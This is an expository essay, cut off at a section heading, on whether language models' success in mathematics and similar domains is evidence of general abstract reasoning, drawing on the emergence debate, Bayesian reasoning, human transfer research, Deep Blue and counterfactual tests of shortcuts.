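# Whether a Model's Reasoning in One Domain Shows General Abstract Reasoning, and How to Limit Such Claims

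## What does it mean to say that a model reasons abstractly?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models first drew attention for their fluent prose, and they now also solve competition problems in mathematics, write working software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Many people conclude that the models have acquired a general ability to reason. Others think the successes show much less. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

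Abstract reasoning means finding a rule or relation that does not depend on the objects it appears in, and applying it to new ones. A child who notices that three apples plus two apples make as many as two plus three, and expects the same of marbles, has reasoned abstractly about addition. A general reasoning ability is broader, supporting success across many kinds of problem, including kinds the system never trained on. A domain is a family of problems that share subject matter, format and methods, such as competition mathematics or grid puzzles.

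### The inference and its critics

Spelled out, the usual argument from success to general ability has four steps:

1. The model solves hard problems in one domain, say mathematics.
2. People need abstract reasoning to solve such problems.
3. So the model reasons abstractly.
4. So the model will do well in other domains.

People seldom state the argument this bluntly, and its everyday form leaves out step 2. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes that form: researchers report a good score on a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) as though the score were itself a general capacity for mathematical reasoning.

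Critics reject different steps of the argument, and evidence that answers one critic may not answer the others. Some doubt step 1 because the training data may have included the test problems or close variants of them, in which case the model recalled solutions instead of working them out. Kearns lists this problem, called contamination, alongside wrongly labelled answers and selective reporting by companies. A new proof of an open problem avoids the simplest form of this objection, since no one had written the answer down.

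Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts step 2 for people but not for machines. His example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general capacity that would also have worked for many other skills. A chess program did not acquire its skill this way, and that skill may come entirely from the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it.

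Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny step 3, that the model reasons. They focus on abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone finds the lawn wet and supposes that it rained. They argue that a model's output resembles abduction because the training text contains human reasoning, and that the model reproduces associations from that text without testing any hypothesis. They accept that models score close to human level on some multiple-choice tests of abduction, so no score of that kind could refute them. Much of their case rests on the fact that a model draws each next word from a learned probability distribution. This doesn't settle whether the model reasons, because some computation has to produce the probabilities, and that computation could in principle apply a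 rule.

The mathematical results of 2026 made doubts about step 4, the forecast of success elsewhere, more pressing. After OpenAI released a large batch of these results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward artificial general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, the training or the failure rate. Marcus saw no way to tell without them, so he suspended judgement on step 4.

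### How training changed the claim

Whether success in mathematics is surprising depends on what the developers trained the model to do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. It begins with a network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, have random values. In pretraining, developers feed the network up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. The network predicts each token from those before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer to each prediction is already in the text.

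A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers next use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. These often include step-by-step solutions in mathematics, science and programming produced by a stronger model. Preference tuning then steers the model toward answers that people find acceptable. For subjects with checkable answers, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward of plus one if an automatic check finds its answer right and minus one if wrong. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the more successful attempts. The check covers only the final answer, so training strengthens whatever method produced a right answer, even an unsound one.

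The claim that caught attention in 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it reached 13 billion parameters, where its score jumped. Another example was multi-step reasoning. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting) beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Wei and colleagues noted that pretraining does not explicitly include such tasks. This made the abilities look like a sign of something more general.

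Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an $L$-digit answer right with probability $p$. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, and errors are independent, the score is about $p^L$. With five digits, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits, $L(1-p)$, falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

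"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent leaps in ability as models grow result from how their answers are scored. On two arithmetic tasks, models of the GPT-3 family showed a leap under all-or-nothing scoring, but it disappeared when the same outputs were rescored with a measure that gives partial credit. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. The paper also reviews the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and reports that over 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

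Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They granted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but answered that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes one of the smooth replacements, the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Suppose a four-option test has correct answers spread evenly across the options. A model that always puts all its probability on the same letter scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives each option equal probability scores 0.75, where lower is better. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. So a smooth metric can show progress where there is none, and a smooth curve is weak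 evidence that an ability grew smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under one metric and gradual under another.

Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually matters less for abstract reasoning than the heated dispute suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo questioned how sharply and unpredictably abilities appear, but their own curves show larger models doing better at arithmetic. An ability that grows out of text prediction is a side effect however quickly it develops.

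The change in training matters more. Since late 2024, developers have released models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, designed for mathematics, code and similar tasks and trained to produce long chains of reasoning. Some developers now also increase the share of mathematics and code in the later stages of pretraining. GPT-3's ability to do three-digit addition was a side effect of its training, but developers now deliberately train models to be good at mathematics. If general reasoning still arises as a side effect, the place to look for it is in domains where developers have supplied little practice and no automatic check.

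### Four claims of rising strength

"The model can reason" may mean any of four things:

- It solved these problems.
- It is reliable across the domain, including on problems nobody picked to show it off.
- It uses abstract rules in the domain, so that a change of names, numbers or setting leaves the method intact.
- It has a general reasoning ability, which extends to domains outside its training.

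Solving some problems in a domain is far from mastering it, and mathematics is an example. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called the results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. But he doubted that models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because they work so much faster than humans that they would then have produced many more results. His remarks describe only that month, and he expected them to date quickly. His argument is still useful because missing results, which a list of successes leaves out, are evidence about ability across a whole domain.

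Showing that a model uses a rule takes a different kind of evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a program that looks up sums in a memorised table with a network that has learned a general procedure for adding. Only the network can handle sums that are not in the table, and they would call it competent even if its procedure were nothing like a person's. A test that uses only sums from the table cannot distinguish the two, so a system can be perfectly reliable on a narrow test without using a rule. Systems also sometimes have the right procedure and still get answers wrong.

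### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. The two don't always match. A student can pass an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject well and fail from nerves.

Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without the word "knowledge", so that it can apply to machines without treating them as people. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A language model can perform below its competence, much as a nervous person can. For example, developers can limit how much reasoning text a model produces before it answers, and the same model may fail a problem under a tight limit and solve it under a looser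 one. The failure is then poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. A dispute over whether GPT-3 could solve letter-string analogies also depended on whether its failures showed a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers doubt a model's successes much more readily than its failures, and they consider this habit a form of anthropocentric bias.

However, "ideal conditions" can be defined too loosely. Someone defending a claim of competence can blame any failure on the prompt, the time limit or the software around the model. If no failure can count against the claim, it can't be used to predict what the model will do. The distinction is only useful if the tester says beforehand which conditions count as ideal.

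### Skill and intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, so even real competence at mathematics would not amount to intelligence in his sense. His measure takes account of what the system started with (its priors), how much experience it received, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the test. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Skill alone shows little, because developers can produce any level of it with unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

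In Chollet's formal version, an "intelligent system" produces "skill programs". An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces for one game is a skill program. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Once its parameters are fixed after training, it looks like a skill program produced by the training process. But it can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, and to that extent it acquires some skills itself.

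An old complaint against definitions of this sort, described by the writer Pamela McCorduck, is that whenever a machine did something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which the programmers carried out, with the product they made. He accepts that, as a result, no score on a single task shows intelligence unless the task itself consists in learning new skills across a broad range. The ARC grid puzzles are his attempt at such a test.

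Chollet also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done, and he does not present his definition as the only valid one. Enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to overlook that a system could succeed across many domains, including new ones, and still rank low on his measure because it needed an enormous amount of training.

### The main positions

*Why reasoning models will generalize*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early 2025 that a general ability was emerging. It claimed that working step by step suits the way language models process information, and that training on checkable problems teaches a model to use more computation on harder ones, which should help in almost any domain. It still predicted "spiky" abilities that differ a good deal between domains. Floridi, Morley and their co-authors hold instead that models succeed by using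 learned patterns of text, including the patterns in which people set out their reasoning.

A middle position is that the ability is real but uneven. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude this about language, where they say models have near-human mastery of linguistic form, but an understanding of language in use that is genuine but patchy and tied to the statistics of the training data.

Still others think the question is badly posed. van Duijn and colleagues call the philosophical side of the dispute over understanding partly a dispute about words. They cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, and a suggestion by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that the question may have no single answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026),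 Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do, and how researchers could measure it better. Some of the disagreement is indeed about words, since two people can accept all the same test results while one reserves "reasoning" for what humans do and the other applies it to any general procedure. Step 4 is harder to treat this way, because whether a model does well in domains outside its training does not depend on what anyone calls the process.

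## When is success in one domain evidence of a general ability?

A success supports the hypothesis that a system has a general reasoning ability to the degree that the success is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With $S$ for the success and $G$ for the hypothesis, the measure of support is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not-}G)}$$

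The numerator is the probability that a system with the general ability would succeed, and the denominator is the probability that a system without it would. If the ratio is 1, the success doesn't change the probability of $G$, however impressive it looks. Calculating the probability of $G$ after the success also requires a prior, which is the probability given to $G$ before seeing the result. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on $G$ after the success equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

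### The same score on two tests

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that a model has a general reasoning ability, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass a certain mathematics test 80% of the time. The figure is below 100% because a good general reasoner can still fail a hard problem. They still need to know the chance that a narrow system, meaning one without the general ability, would pass.

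If a narrow system would pass half the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.29. If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 16, so the odds rise to 4 and the probability to 0.8. The same arithmetic works for a failure, using the chances of failing instead of passing.

| Chance that a narrow system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of $G$ after a pass | Probability of $G$ after a failure |
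|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The model's score could be identical on the two tests. All the difference comes from what other kinds of system could have done.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. A sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.01 and accepts the likelihood ratio of 16 ends at about 0.14, while an enthusiast who starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.94. Neither has made a mistake, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the model has a general ability. Much of the public argument over language models probably has this form.

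"Not-$G$" covers many different systems. One has memorised the answers. Another uses a shortcut, a way of getting right answers that works on the test but fails when incidental features of the problem change. A third really does reason abstractly about mathematics and can do nothing of the kind elsewhere. The chance of success without general ability is an average over all of these, weighted by how plausible each one is:

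$$P(S \mid \text{not-}G) = \sum_i P(S \mid N_i)\, P(N_i \mid \text{not-}G)$$

where each $N_i$ is one way of being narrow. Ruling out memorisation, as a proof of an open problem largely does, removes one term from the sum and leaves the others. And if nobody has thought of one of the ways, the estimate will be too low and the success will look more telling than it is.

The formula does not include how hard people find the task, which matters only if it affects the chance that a narrow system would succeed. Often it does not. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator does it every time, so its success is no evidence of a general ability. Success at a task that any child can do may be good evidence if narrow systems usually fail at it.

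### Choosing the domain after the success

The likelihood ratio also depends on how people learned of the success. Suppose a narrow system has a 10% chance of doing brilliantly in any one domain and a general system has an 80% chance. If a tester names the domain beforehand and then sees a brilliant result, the ratio is 8, which raises a prior probability of 0.2 that the system is general to 0.67.

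Now suppose that the developers try the system in ten domains, with independent results, and announce the best one. The chance that a narrow system shines in at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A general system is almost certain to do very well in at least one domain. The likelihood ratio for the announcement is therefore about 1.5, which raises the prior of 0.2 only to 0.28. Treating the successful domain as if the tester had picked it in advance overstates the evidence about fivefold. This can happen without anyone intending it, because journalists report striking results and readers remember them.

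The complete record would be far more informative than the announcement. With these figures, each success multiplies the odds on $G$ by 8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Five successes and five failures raise the odds about eighteenfold, while one success and nine failures cut them by a factor of nearly 100,000. The announced success could be the same proof in both cases. Real results are not independent, so these factors are too extreme, but they show why Marcus was right to care about the failure rate that OpenAI had not disclosed.

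### Successes with a shared cause

A second error is to multiply likelihood ratios for successes that are not independent. Suppose a model does well at both mathematics and programming. Developers train heavily on both subjects, and that training could explain both successes, so counting them as separate evidence is only sometimes legitimate.

To put numbers on this, let there be a 20% chance that the developers of a narrow system trained it heavily in both domains. With heavy training it succeeds at each with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.05. Its overall chance of success in mathematics is then

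$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

A general system succeeds at each with probability 0.8, so the first success has a ratio of 0.8/0.22, about 3.6, and moves the prior of 0.2 to 0.48. If the second success were independent, it would bring another factor of 3.6, and the probability would reach 0.77. But the chance that the narrow system succeeds at both is

$$0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.164$$

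and the chance for the general system is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correct ratio for the pair is about 3.9, which gives a probability of 0.49. The second success has added almost nothing, because the first one had already made heavy training the likeliest explanation for a narrow system, and heavy training leads one to expect the second.

Success in a domain that the developers had no reason to train for would be much stronger evidence of a general ability. Knowing what the training contained would also help a great deal, but outsiders seldom know this.

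### Why the inference works for people

Employers and teachers often infer general ability from success in one subject, and with people the inference has some basis. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman examined 123 people, including village schoolchildren, boys at a more select school, and adults. He measured how finely they could distinguish sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence.

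Spearman did not want to decide in advance what intelligence was, so he estimated it in four ways. He used pupils' rank in school examinations, the same rank with the effect of age removed, their teachers' impressions, and their common sense. To measure common sense, he asked the oldest child in the village group to rank her companions by their sharpness out of school, and checked her list against the second oldest child's. He then calculated how closely people's rank in one ability matched their rank in another. Careless measurement makes two abilities look less related than they are, so he divided each correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements agreed. For example, an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes about 0.63 if repeated measurements of each ability correlate at 0.64. He concluded that all intellectual abilities share a common element, later known as $g$.

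Spearman's correlations do not prove that a single ability enters into every test. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, recounts how Godfrey Thomson used dice experiments to show that overlapping group factors could produce the same pattern. A group factor is an ability that some tests draw on and others do not. If any two tests share a few of these factors, their scores will correlate even without an ability common to all the tests. It hardly matters who was right when a teacher expects a pupil who is good at Latin to be good at mathematics, because that everyday inference relies only on the correlation.

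The correlation is also weaker than people tend to assume. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 69% of chess players score above the average non-player and nearly a third score below, compared with an even split if the groups did not differ. Stronger players also tend to have higher cognitive ability than weaker ones.

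The inference is reasonable for people because they have few narrow routes to success. Nobody can read a large share of all published mathematics or examine millions of chess positions in a second. People have similar brains and limited hours to learn, so someone who gets far in a demanding subject has usually learned quickly, and quick learning helps in other subjects. Chollet objected that chess programs reach the same skill in a different way. In the formula, $P(S \mid \text{not-}G)$ is therefore fairly low for a person but may be high for a machine.

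### What practice does

This evidence doesn't show that practising chess makes a person better at other things. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested directly whether practice at one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both e and s until they were much faster. The experimenters tested them on other marking tasks before and after. In another, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess. Their estimates of other shapes improved too, but nearly always by less than their estimates of rectangles like those they had practised on.

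Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements, such as a remembered standard of size or a habit of correcting for a tendency to guess too low. They also recognized that a correlation between two abilities does not by itself show that practice at one improves the other, because some people may be born with more of both.

Later psychologists distinguish near transfer, as when algebra helps with geometry, from far transfer, as when algebra helps with Chinese. Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on children and young adolescents to see whether chess lessons, music lessons or exercises for working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time) improved other cognitive skills and schoolwork. At first glance, the training helped, by 0.12 to 0.34 standard deviations.

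The gains shrank when the experiments were better designed. Many studies used a passive control group, which did nothing special. The trained children might then improve only because they expected to, or because a new activity had excited them. An active control group does a different new activity so that it gets the same boost.

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
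|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with active controls. The experiments could therefore detect transfer, so insensitive tests alone don't explain the near-zero results for distant skills.

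Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, discuss a larger analysis of 332 samples and 21,968 participants, which added video games, exercise games and older adults. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It was 0.00 with active controls only and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Many researchers in the field object to pooling different kinds of training, because an average could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala reply that if some kinds worked and others did not, their average effects should differ by more than chance would produce. After the corrections, the variance between those averages was 0.00014, when sampling error alone should produce about 0.003. This is a strong reply for the programmes in the data, though chess contributed only three samples with active controls. It is weaker for years of schooling, because most of the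 programmes were fairly short. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review of sports training by other researchers, reaches the same conclusion. It is not independent evidence, however, because it relies on a pooled analysis by Sala and colleagues for the psychology.

Whether abilities correlate across individuals is a separate question from whether training in one transfers to others. Good chess players tend to be good at other things, but teaching children chess does not reliably make them good at other things. The correlation is better explained by able people taking up chess and doing well at it.

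This matters for language models because a model's skill at mathematics comes largely from training in mathematics. The closer human comparison is with the children who received chess lessons, whose success at chess was a poor guide to their other abilities. But models may not learn as children do, and only training experiments on models can show how far their skills transfer. Spearman's finding describes how abilities vary across people, so whether scores also correlate across models has to be measured on models.

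### Chess as a test of the inference

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people had long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Researchers applied this inference to a chess-playing computer before anyone had built one, and later found out whether it held. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, argued that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow the meaning of "thinking".

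In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the lines but dates them to 1973.) Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

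In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat anyone. A program that could do so would have general intelligence. It might respond to a request for a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry," because it would be as temperamental as people are.

Hofstadter thought so because Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player, had persuaded him that human experts choose moves by recognising kinds of position and the strategies that suit them, while programs of the time searched through long sequences of moves. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the top without the human ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Hofstadter put $P(S \mid \text{not-}G)$ at almost zero, so a program that beat the champion would almost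 certainly have general intelligence unless the prior was also close to zero.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, using the method Hearst had thought hopeless. A chess program of this type starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, because with about 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical game, there would be more than $10^{130}$ lines. Instead, it stops at a certain depth and gives each position there a numerical score, based on such things as the pieces left on the board. It then works backwards, choosing the best move for each side at every turn, and plays the first move of the resulting line. It saves time by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. Specialised hardware let Deep Blue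 do this fast enough to beat Kasparov.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis had already judged Hofstadter's prediction disproved after an earlier match in February 1996, in which Deep Blue won the first game but lost overall. Davis wrote that the program was "built on the narrowest possible principles". It could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one. Any beginner can answer the second question, because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of one colour. A few such questions would have been better evidence of how general Deep Blue's abilities were than its win over the champion.

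Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point. Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak, and steering towards those positions. Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this can adapt in ways that Deep Blue could not, even if a later version were to win anyway. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 fits his view. It showed that a machine could win at chess without that ability, but left open how useful the ability is elsewhere.

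Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before the decisive match. "I used to think chess required thought", he says in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from February 1996 carried by the Spokesman-Review, but he had since realised that it did not. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

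After Deep Blue's win, it was reasonable to stop inferring general ability from success at chess, though this can look like moving the goalposts. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, remarked on how many people rushed to deny that the winner was intelligent. But Deep Blue was clearly narrow and played at the champion's level, so the chance that a narrow system could do this was not close to zero, and the estimate had to be raised.

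Hofstadter could also reasonably have become less confident about other domains, but he turned instead to music and literature, which he thought demanded more than chess. Then EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, produced a mazurka in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter had it played at a leading music school alongside a little-known piece by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the real one. According to Melanie Mitchell, who was there, he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

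Experts also misjudged how soon success would come. Simon had predicted ten years, but it took forty, and he said in 1996 that he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. McDermott had told his students after the 1996 match that computers were many years from challenging the best players. The Spokesman-Review also reports a disagreement over whether Deep Blue was thinking. Simon said it was, because it could discard useless moves, while the philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. Neither answer would have helped predict what else the machine could do.

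### From Deep Blue to language models

Hofstadter knew about brute-force search but underestimated what a narrow chess system could do with it. The abilities of narrow systems are no easier to estimate today. Training a language model on enormous numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check may similarly carry it much further in mathematics than anyone would guess from the way people learn the subject. Naming the test in advance doesn't prevent this error. Shannon, Newell and Hofstadter all picked chess long before a machine won, and the inference from success at chess to general ability still failed.

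Deep Blue and language models differ in other respects. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its engineers knew it. The probability that it had a general ability was practically zero before the match, and a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The match tested Hofstadter's rule of inference but provided no new evidence about how general Deep Blue was. A language model that solves a hard problem in mathematics can also discuss poetry, draft a contract, and explain why a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. Nobody can dismiss its generality in advance, so a success in mathematics can properly raise the probability that it has a general ability.

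It is harder to say how much that breadth adds to the evidence for a general ability. It comes largely from one source, training text that covers nearly every subject people write about, so good answers on contracts and chess are not independent pieces of evidence. Someone who doubts that the model has a general ability would have to suppose that it learned thousands of separate skills from the text, rather than a single skill like Deep Blue's. Such a model would do well at most familiar tasks and badly at tasks unlike anything in its training.

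## Can models give right answers by shortcuts?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him for a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying things that should make no difference to anyone who can add. Hans did well when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, but otherwise he usually got it wrong. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly made a tiny movement when the tapping reached the right number, and that Hans had learned to stop when he saw it.

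Hans reached his right answers by a shortcut, though von Osten was not cheating. More correct sums in front of a questioner who knew the answers would not have revealed the shortcut. Neural networks pick up shortcuts in much the same way, because in training a cue that happens to accompany the right answer works as well as the reasoning the developers intended. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), distinguishes plain failure from a subtler kind, in which a model appears to perform adequately but becomes unreliable when the task changes slightly.

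### Changing the conditions and keeping the reasoning

Pfungst's approach works on language models too, through counterfactual tasks. These are familiar tasks with one convention changed, so that they require the same reasoning but remembered answers are no longer correct.

Addition in base 9 is a simple example. In ordinary base 10 arithmetic, the digits run from 0 to 9 and a column carries a 1 to the left when it reaches ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 reaches nine, so the right-hand column becomes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also reaches nine, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, though the second may take longer, but someone who has only memorised that 27 and 62 make 89 will get the second one wrong.

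Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built a set of tests on this idea. They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the problem and $w$ is the background conditions, such as the number base. Most tests of a model vary only $x$, but Wu and colleagues also varied $w$. They used 11 tasks: adding, running code, writing code, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, logical deduction, locating objects by compass direction, drawing, fingering chords, recalling melodies, judging chess openings, and the card game SET. They tested GPT-4 and up to three other models of the time on each task, under both the usual conditions and changed ones. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

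| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Deciding whether premises imply a conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Locating objects by compass direction | The compass turns by 90 degrees | 98.0% | 24.0% |
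| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set of three cards in SET | The rule for one attribute reverses | 100.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 did worse on every altered version, sometimes far worse, but it mostly stayed above chance. In SET, it had to pick one card out of ten and scored 61%, while guessing would have scored 10%. It came closest to chance in chess, where half the openings were legal and guessing would have scored 50%. On addition problems, the other models' results illustrate total dependence on base 10. Claude 1.3, for example, scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 when it answered directly.

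A model could also fail an altered task because it misunderstood the change. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, such as naming the next whole number in base 9, and GPT-4 passed 90% of them. Another possibility is that the altered task is harder. This is plausible for melodies, because a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may take the extra step of recalling it in the usual key and then converting it. It fits the arithmetic less well. Base 16 needs five more digit symbols than base 11, yet GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11. Programmers often use base 16, while hardly anyone uses base 11, so how often a base appears in the training text predicts the scores better than how hard it is.

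Wu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to memorisation, noting that GPT-4's score on four-digit sums fell only to 83.4% in base 10 but to 14.6% in base 9. Memory of particular sums is an unlikely explanation, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 more probably had a well-practised method that worked in base 10 and did not transfer to base 9. A shortcut can be a real procedure with one convention built into it, as well as a stored answer.

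### GPT-3 and the students

The best-known claim that abstract reasoning had emerged from text prediction was about analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. Two kinds, verbal analogies and analogies between stories, were multiple-choice. The other two were puzzles in which GPT-3 had to work out a rule and produce the answer itself.

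One of the study's tests, the digit matrices, was created for it and imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test made of shapes in a three-by-three grid. A simple version has the rows 1 3 5, then 2 4 6, then 3 5 and a blank. The rule is to add two at each step, so the answer is 7. Harder versions combined up to three rules or used logical relations between sets of digits. GPT-3 had no examples to learn from, and its odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times those of the 40 students. The students' scores varied widely, and one student got everything right.

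The other puzzle used strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the one after it. There were six such rules:

- adding the next letter
- replacing the last letter with its successor
- replacing the first letter with its predecessor
- removing a repeated letter
- correcting a letter that is out of place
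- sorting the letters

Some problems also required generalizing the rule, for instance to a reversed string or to words such as "cold cool warm". GPT-3 again did better than the average of 57 students, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times as high, and it tended to do worse on the problems that the students found hard.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned to solve analogies without direct training. They had decent grounds, since GPT-3 could not have remembered the answers to digit matrices, which nobody had published before.

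### Scrambling the alphabet

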